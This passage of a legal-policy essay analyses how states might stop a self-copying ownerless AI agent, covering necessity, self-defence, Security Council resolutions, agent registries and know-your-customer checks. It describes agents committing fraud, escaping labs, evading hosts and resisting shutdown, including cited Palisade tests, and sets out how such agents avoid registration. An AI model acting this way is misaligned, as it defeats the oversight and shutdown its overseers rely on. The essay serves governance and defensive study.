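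Portugal probably meets the fifth condition because it had no part in building the agent. A government would be in a weaker position if it had paid for the agent's development, or had ignored warnings while the agent ran on its territory for months.

On these facts, a brief, narrow operation against copy C could qualify as necessity. The host state would still be free to resist it, since necessity excuses a breach without giving anyone a right to commit it. Portugal might also have to compensate for any damage, as Hungary conceded it would have had to do if its own plea of necessity had succeeded.

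*The plea of necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) calls necessity an often overlooked response to hostile cyber operations. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) gives more weight to the risk of abuse, because computer attacks are frequent and fast and a government decides for itself, at least at first, whether it faces an emergency. The risk is greater with ownerless agents, because a government that wanted to break into a rival's data centre could say it was chasing an agent there, and the rival would struggle to prove that no agent had existed. Publishing the evidence afterwards would help, though Article 25 doesn't require it.

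### Self-defence against an agent

Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Portugal could then take steps that none of the other options allow, such as bombing the data centre that houses copy C.

The threshold for an armed attack is high. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, most commentators count only grave uses of force, which typically kill or injure people or damage or destroy property. The United States is unusual in holding that any illegal use of force is enough. Fraud falls far short of both standards. Slovenia's examples of an armed attack include a computer operation that disables air-traffic control and causes a crash. Slovenia would also add up the effects of a series of smaller operations. The midnight blackout might qualify if people died in hospitals, but not if the lights only went out for an hour.

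It is also unclear whether an agent can commit an armed attack. Many governments accept that a terrorist group can, but such a group consists of people who mean to do harm. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice asked whether certain attacks had been aimed specifically at the United States. An agent that brought down a hospital's network while looking for spare computing power would not have been aiming at anyone. If it deliberately cut the power to collect a ransom, this would look much more like an attack, and if people were dying, a government would probably respond before the question of whether software can have intentions was settled.

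Even if an armed attack has occurred, the state where copy C is located did not commit it. Some governments claim that they may use force there anyway if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, relies on a 2016 survey of states' statements. Ten states had explicitly endorsed the claim: Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Belgium, Iran and South Africa had used similar reasoning. Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela rejected the claim when the United States and its allies bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

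Russia's support for the argument is doubtful. Russia used it in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 called operations in Syria unlawful unless Syria or the UN Security Council approved them. France rejected the argument in the case of cyberattacks, saying in 2019 that a state's failure to stop hackers on its territory does not entitle the victim to use force there. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that governments in the UN talks could not even agree on how self-defence applies to computer operations.

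Terranova fears that AI will make this claim more dangerous for poor countries, which are the least able to stop armed groups from using AI weapons on their territory. Terranova would therefore drop the word "unable" and let states act only when a government is unwilling. This would protect copy B's host state, which wants to help but lacks the means, but not copy C's host state, which could act and chooses not to.

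Self-defence gives Portugal few extra options as long as it can reach copy C through a network. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, so Portugal may not send a missile if a command can freeze the program. *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) applies both requirements to defensive computer operations.

### Bombing the Torrey Canyon

States have sometimes made a standing rule after an emergency. On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Oil spread towards the coast, and attempts to refloat the ship failed. On 28 March, British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

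Britain attacked a foreign ship on the high seas without the flag state's permission. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) treats the episode as an example of necessity. Britain gave no legal justification but stressed that the danger was extreme and that all other measures had failed, and no government protested.

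In 1969 states agreed on the Intervention Convention so that governments in this position would have rules to follow. After a collision, grounding or similar accident on the high seas, a coastal state may take the measures needed to prevent grave and imminent danger to its coast from oil. It must first consult the flag state and notify the owners it knows of, unless there is no time. It may also consult experts from a list kept by what is now the International Maritime Organization. Its measures must be proportionate to the threatened damage, and it must pay compensation if they are not. A 1973 protocol extended the rules to other dangerous substances.

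Much of this could work for software. The treaty depends on danger rather than guilt, so it could apply to a machine even when there is no culprit. A software version would need to define the equivalent of a shipwreck, such as an agent that is causing serious damage and that nobody has been able to stop. It would also need a list of technicians who could confirm at short notice that copy C belonged to such an agent. States would have to contact the host state and the hosting firm before acting, and a fund or insurer would have to pay honest customers whose programs went down.

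It would also require host states to let foreign officials act inside their territory. The 1969 treaty required less, because flag states gave up only some of their exclusive authority over their ships on the high seas. Governments might accept a short list of measures, such as freezing one program for 48 hours, if they could do the same in return. But copy C's host state would have strong reasons not to join.

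### Resolution 1816 and the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind states that would never agree to such a treaty. In June 2008 it adopted Resolution 1816, the precedent usually cited for letting foreign forces enter a state's territory to act against criminals. Pirates off Somalia were escaping foreign warships by fleeing into Somali territorial waters, where the law of piracy did not apply. For six months, the resolution let states that cooperated with Somalia's transitional government enter those waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates. That government had to notify the UN of each state it was willing to admit.

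That December, a second resolution extended the permission to operations on land. Under it, an EU helicopter destroyed pirate boats on a Somali beach in May 2012. The council renewed the arrangement for more than 13 years before letting it lapse in March 2022.

Somalia had consented to all of this, as the first resolution recorded. That consent might have been legally sufficient, although the transitional government controlled little of the country and some states may have doubted its authority. The council also stated that the resolution applied only to Somalia and created no customary rule. Because the arrangement rested on consent, it would suit copy B, whose host state wants help. A similar resolution could name the states allowed to assist, set an end date and reassure a hosting firm that the foreign technicians were acting lawfully.

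For copy C, the council would have to go further and override a government's refusal. It can do this under Chapter VII of the Charter if it finds a threat to international peace. Resolution 1816 found only that piracy was making the existing crisis in Somalia worse, not that piracy was such a threat by itself. But the council has read the phrase broadly at other times, and in 2014 applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. An agent that blacks out cities could count as such a threat, though one that defrauds savers almost certainly would not.

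The UN Security Council could act without sending anyone to the machine. Under Article 41 of the Charter, it can order all member states to interrupt communications with a state, fully or in part. It could therefore require members to make their network companies refuse traffic from copy C's host. If that failed, it could authorise states to disable the copy directly.

Either measure needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. If copy C ran in one of those five countries, or in a close ally's data centre, a single government could block the resolution. Negotiations would take days at best, and copy C could move to another country while they continued. A useful resolution would therefore have to name the agent instead of the machine or the host state, so that the permission covered every copy, including copy D, wherever it ran.

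## What new rules have been proposed, and which gaps would they close?

A Security Council resolution aimed at the agent instead of one machine would have to identify the agent, and nobody can do that at present. Copy A's host sees a customer account, investigators see a wallet address, and no register connects the account or the address to the other three copies. Several lawyers and policy writers want to close this gap first, by giving every AI agent an official identity.

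### A number for every agent

Dean Ball proposes in Hyperdimensional that each agent should have one permanent identifier, much as Americans keep one Social Security number for life. When an agent ordered goods or opened an account, the other party could see whose agent it was. Ownerless agents would also have identifiers, but these wouldn't be linked to a person. If an ownerless agent committed a crime, businesses could blacklist its identifier and the authorities could freeze its money. Ball would let law-abiding ownerless agents trade, but would make it hard for them to buy houses or operate machinery such as bulldozers.

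Ball leaves open what the number would attach to. If each running copy has its own number, blacklisting copy B leaves the other three free to trade. If the number belongs to the model, one agent's crimes could get every ownerless agent on that model blacklisted. Ball thinks this might give the AI agents that do research at AI companies a reason to make later models behave well. It could also put an honest translation agent out of business because of another agent's fraud, and Ball accepts that the threshold for blacklisting would probably have to be much higher than one crime.

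People would need identifiers as well, since otherwise nobody could tell who owned an agent. Ball wants to keep anonymous speech, but not anonymous accounts for large amounts of cloud computing. He admits nobody is close to building such a system and doubts that the US government could lead the work, partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, makes a more general case for registering agents in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). In her view, more detailed rules depend on registers. Companies have to register, partly so that people who deal with them know whom to sue, but agents can buy things and make deals without any comparable registration.

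Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person. Software would check the agent's actions against its contracts and current law as it acted, and revoking its authority would work as a legal kill switch.

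An ownerless agent could not register under that scheme, because it has no person to be tied to. Ball's scheme would let it register, which is better for honest ownerless agents and would give investigators a record of them before anything went wrong.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a scenario in which a Claude agent makes 17 copies of itself to fix a family's slow internet. The copies work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the family's home because their network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

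Arbel and colleagues propose two kinds of identity for governing such agents. *Thin* identity links each action to the human who should be held responsible for it. *Thick* identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that penalties fall on the agent whose behaviour the law is trying to change.

They use twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identity is needed. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, a court has to punish both. Otherwise, the one it catches will willingly take the blame and pass her money to her sister. The four copies are like the twins in the second case because they share a goal and a wallet. A fine on copy B would achieve nothing unless it reached the money that the others can spend.

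Not every agent will regard its copies this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed.

One proposed remedy is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* explains that the certificate would contain a public key, and that whoever acts for the company would prove their authority by signing with the matching private key. An agent's acts would not legally count as the company's without the certificate.

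The certificate directly identifies the human owners, which establishes thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time, because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and a manager that gives control to an agent with different goals may lose both. A-corps that make this mistake often will go broke, and the survivors should behave more and more like single agents. They are also expected to obey the law, even if none of the AI agents inside cares about it, because paying damages would use up money they need.

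This is a sensible design for agents with owners, but Pearson points out that it assumes an owner, and the agents that worry Pearson have none. The four-copy agent would have to find one, and it could pay a stranger to own an A-corp on paper, just as it could with an ordinary company. The agent's victims would then have someone to sue, but the company might hold only as much money as the agent chose to leave in it.

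A fine would do little to deter an agent with nothing to lose, so Pearson considers requiring agents to post capital before they can register, as banks must hold capital against losses. But an ownerless agent would have to earn or borrow that capital before registering, so the system could work only if unregistered agents could already make money. A high requirement would also discourage agents from registering.

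### Agents that never register

An agent that plans to commit fraud has little reason to identify itself. Pearson expects registration to cover mainly agents that were already mostly law-abiding, and lists three ways to avoid it: hosts that ignore the rules, privately owned hardware and stolen credentials.

Pearson takes a reply from Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who bases it on the law on stateless ships. An agent that could not show a registration would be presumed unlawful, and every compliant provider could refuse to serve it. Each company that joined the system would make it more expensive for agents to operate outside it. Pearson would start with computing power, which every agent needs, and suggests that anyone who deals with an unregistered agent could become liable for what it does.

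The comparison with ships works better here than for boarding, because a cloud company can turn away a customer without a foreign state's permission. But copy C already has a host that ignores foreign complaints, and its victims pay because they think a person sent the invoice. A registration requirement would deprive copy C of its honest customers, and perhaps of its access to a rented model, but would not affect the machine it runs on. Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could help cause broad economic instability, and they list participants outside their framework as one of its limits.

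### Should ownerless agents be illegal?

Ball opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents. He argues that if they are all illegal, none can do honest work, so those that exist will turn to crime. He compares this to the war on drugs, which made many of the harms of the drug trade worse. He adds that banning open-weight models would not keep such agents from appearing.

Others would try to prevent such agents by forbidding the dangerous abilities. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later broke into, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they give agents more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

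After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asking governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. One example was a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. Governments had not agreed on such prohibitions by early December 2026.

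The drug comparison is weaker than it looks, because a convicted drug user still has rights and needs to earn a living, whereas a host can shut an agent down. Allowing an agent to do honest work may not keep it from crime either, since Ball himself expects crime to pay better.

Ball's argument is stronger for agents that the authorities cannot find than for copy D, which has something to lose if it has an honest business and a registration worth keeping. A legislature could punish people who release ownerless agents but let lawful agents that already exist register. This is compatible with Ball's view that the law may one day treat deliberate release as a crime. But copy C's host state would not have to adopt either rule, and a releaser who lived there would be safe from prosecution.

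### Laws about legal personality

Legislators have paid more attention to whether an AI system can be a legal person. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies from granting AI legal personhood, and Pearson notes that a few other US states have introduced bills with the same aim. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is one of the broadest. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or managing a company, and make their owners, users or developers responsible for harm. A Missouri bill from the same year, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, is similar.

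Ohio's bill would stop makers from shifting blame onto their AI agents. It would also bar AI agents from managing companies in Ohio, which would make A-corps impossible there. It would do less about an agent whose maker is dead or unknown. The bill would assign an agent's property to the people responsible for the agent, but if there are none, the agent's wallet would still have no owner whom a court could order to pay. The bill also would not make it a crime to release an agent.

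Argentina may instead allow AI agents to own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. According to Pearson, President Javier Milei proposed this early in the summer of 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can hold an agent accountable if it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An agent that holds money does have something to lose, so his objection applies to agents that can hide or abandon their money. Such a law could make Argentina the equivalent of an open ship registry for AI agents, though Argentine judges would at least have a company they could fine or dissolve.

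### Checking who rents the machine

A register is useful only if hosts check it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including names, addresses, payment details and, for companies, their ultimate owners. The rule would also have let the department restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for whole countries that attackers often used. The department had not adopted it when the Trump administration took office a year later.

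The proposal targeted foreign hackers and foreign companies training powerful models. An agent using a real American company, owned on paper by a paid stranger, would have counted as a domestic customer and avoided most of the checks. To be useful against ownerless agents, a rule would have to cover domestic accounts too, and require checks on who can switch off the customer's software as well as who owns the company.

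Janet Egan, who later worked on the CNAS report, and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It would apply only to customers who buy enough computing power to build the most advanced models. This would keep costs down and leave ordinary customers alone, but a copy that costs about a dollar an hour to run would fall far below any such threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that copy would mean checking millions of small customers, including students and hobbyists, and the smallest hosts might be unable to afford the checks.

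Payment companies already do many of these checks. Arbel and colleagues note that American rules require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people so that they can detect fraud and money laundering. From July 2027, an EU regulation will also ban cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts. It will not ban wallets that people or agents run for themselves, so the four-copy agent could keep its wallet but would have more trouble exchanging its cryptocurrency for euros.

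The main weakness of both kinds of check, according to Pearson, is that an agent can pay a person to open the account. Hosts and banks could ask account holders to prove they control the software, for instance by pausing it during a video call, but a paid stranger could pass that test if the agent cooperated. Checks are still worth having because an agent that needs a new accomplice for every account cannot replace lost copies as quickly, and the police can question each accomplice.

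Checks would not affect Copy C while it stayed with its current host, which never makes them. If it tried to move and most other hosts had strict checks, it could choose only from a few lax ones, which might charge more and which investigators could watch.

### What CNAS recommends

The think tank CNAS approaches the problem mostly through developers. Hermes lists its main recommendations:

- AI companies should test for sovereign agents and name them in their safety frameworks.
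- Lawmakers should require transparency and the reporting of incidents.
- Developers and government agencies should build isolated test environments and kill switches.
- Congress should make those who release sovereign agents liable for the harm that follows.
- Government and industry should set up a joint body modelled on the Conficker Working Group.

CNAS describes seven abilities that developers could measure before releasing a model. An agent is minimally sovereign if it has just two of them, the ability to maintain its own hosting and the ability to change its own goals. The other five are acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. Testing would come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

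Isolated test environments are a response to the escapes of the summer of 2026. Blycha and colleagues mention one new example, a platform Nvidia launched in September that confines each agent and can quarantine it from separate hardware if it tries to leave. This would help a company such as OpenAI, which owns the machines, but someone who wants to set an agent free would not use it.

Liability could deter careless companies and some of the rich enthusiasts Ball has met, who have money to lose. It fails when the defendant is bankrupt, anonymous or abroad, so Hermes overstates its reliability in calling it the one lever that has never failed. Courts may soon say more about careless developers. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Unlike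 a claim over the four-copy agent, that case has a rich defendant located in the state that is suing.

The Conficker proposal is the most relevant to agents that are already running outside anyone's control. Conficker was a worm, a self-spreading program, that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Each infected computer used a formula to generate a daily list of web addresses to check for instructions. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked out the formula and blocked the addresses in advance. The worm's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national domains, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help.

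The group kept the authors from taking control of the infected computers, but millions stayed infected because the group had no power to clean them. An agent would be harder to contain, since it makes its own decisions and does not need to contact anyone for instructions. A similar group could still help by comparing account records, recognising the same agent at several hosts and agreeing to close every account in the same minute. This would work against copies A and B, and against copy D if it turned out to be at a member company. Copy C's host would not join, but network companies in the group could agree in advance on when to stop carrying its traffic.

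### Promises between governments

Governments talked a lot about controlling AI in late 2026 but made few binding commitments. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is so far only a plan. Even if every G20 member signed it, a promise to keep humans in control would not set a deadline for a host state to shut down a copy of an agent, or allow anyone else to do so if the state failed.

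The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Donald Trump said they had agreed that joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should always be under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

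A warning sent through a communication channel between states does not by itself oblige the recipient to act. The United States and Russia set up such a channel for computer incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. If a state accepts a duty of due diligence, a warning would at least stop it from claiming that it did not know about a copy of an AI agent.

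UN bodies offer discussion and some voluntary standards. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which may not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can order a state to do anything. The UN's older norms on state conduct online, which the Assembly endorsed in 2015, come closer to a duty to remove copies. Under these voluntary norms, a state should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity from its territory against another state's critical infrastructure. Portugal could cite them if copy C threatened its electricity grid, but hardly over false invoices.

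The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to them.

| Initiative | Status | Duty to shut down copies | Incident channel | Advance consent to foreign action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | British plan for the G20 in 2027 | None proposed | Disclosure of incidents | None proposed |
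| US–China talks | Announcements | None announced | Announced in September 2026 | None announced |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | Forums without power to bind states | No | No | No |
| UN norms on state conduct online | Voluntary | Request to help protect critical infrastructure | UN directory of national contacts | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty text | No | General exchange of information | No |

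The last column has the fewest entries, although the law of the sea has a working model for such rules. In 2004 the United States and Liberia agreed on how to handle ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If American officials ask to board a Liberian ship in international waters and Liberia does not answer within two hours, they may treat its silence as permission. Panama, which then had the world's largest fleet, accepted similar terms.

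States could agree on the same rule for a suspected ownerless agent, so that if one member didn't answer a request, another could freeze one account and preserve its files. Copy B's host state might be glad to join. For copy D, investigators could send the request to every member at once. If none answered within two hours, the investigators could act, and they would have permission as long as the machine was in a member's territory. Honest hosts would want compensation for mistakes, and governments would probably exclude military and official computers.

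Copy C's host state would sign only if it gained something. Members could offer it an incentive by letting their companies sell advanced chips and cloud services only to data centres in member states. A country that makes its own chips could ignore the offer, but one that has to import them might decide that copy C was not worth protecting.
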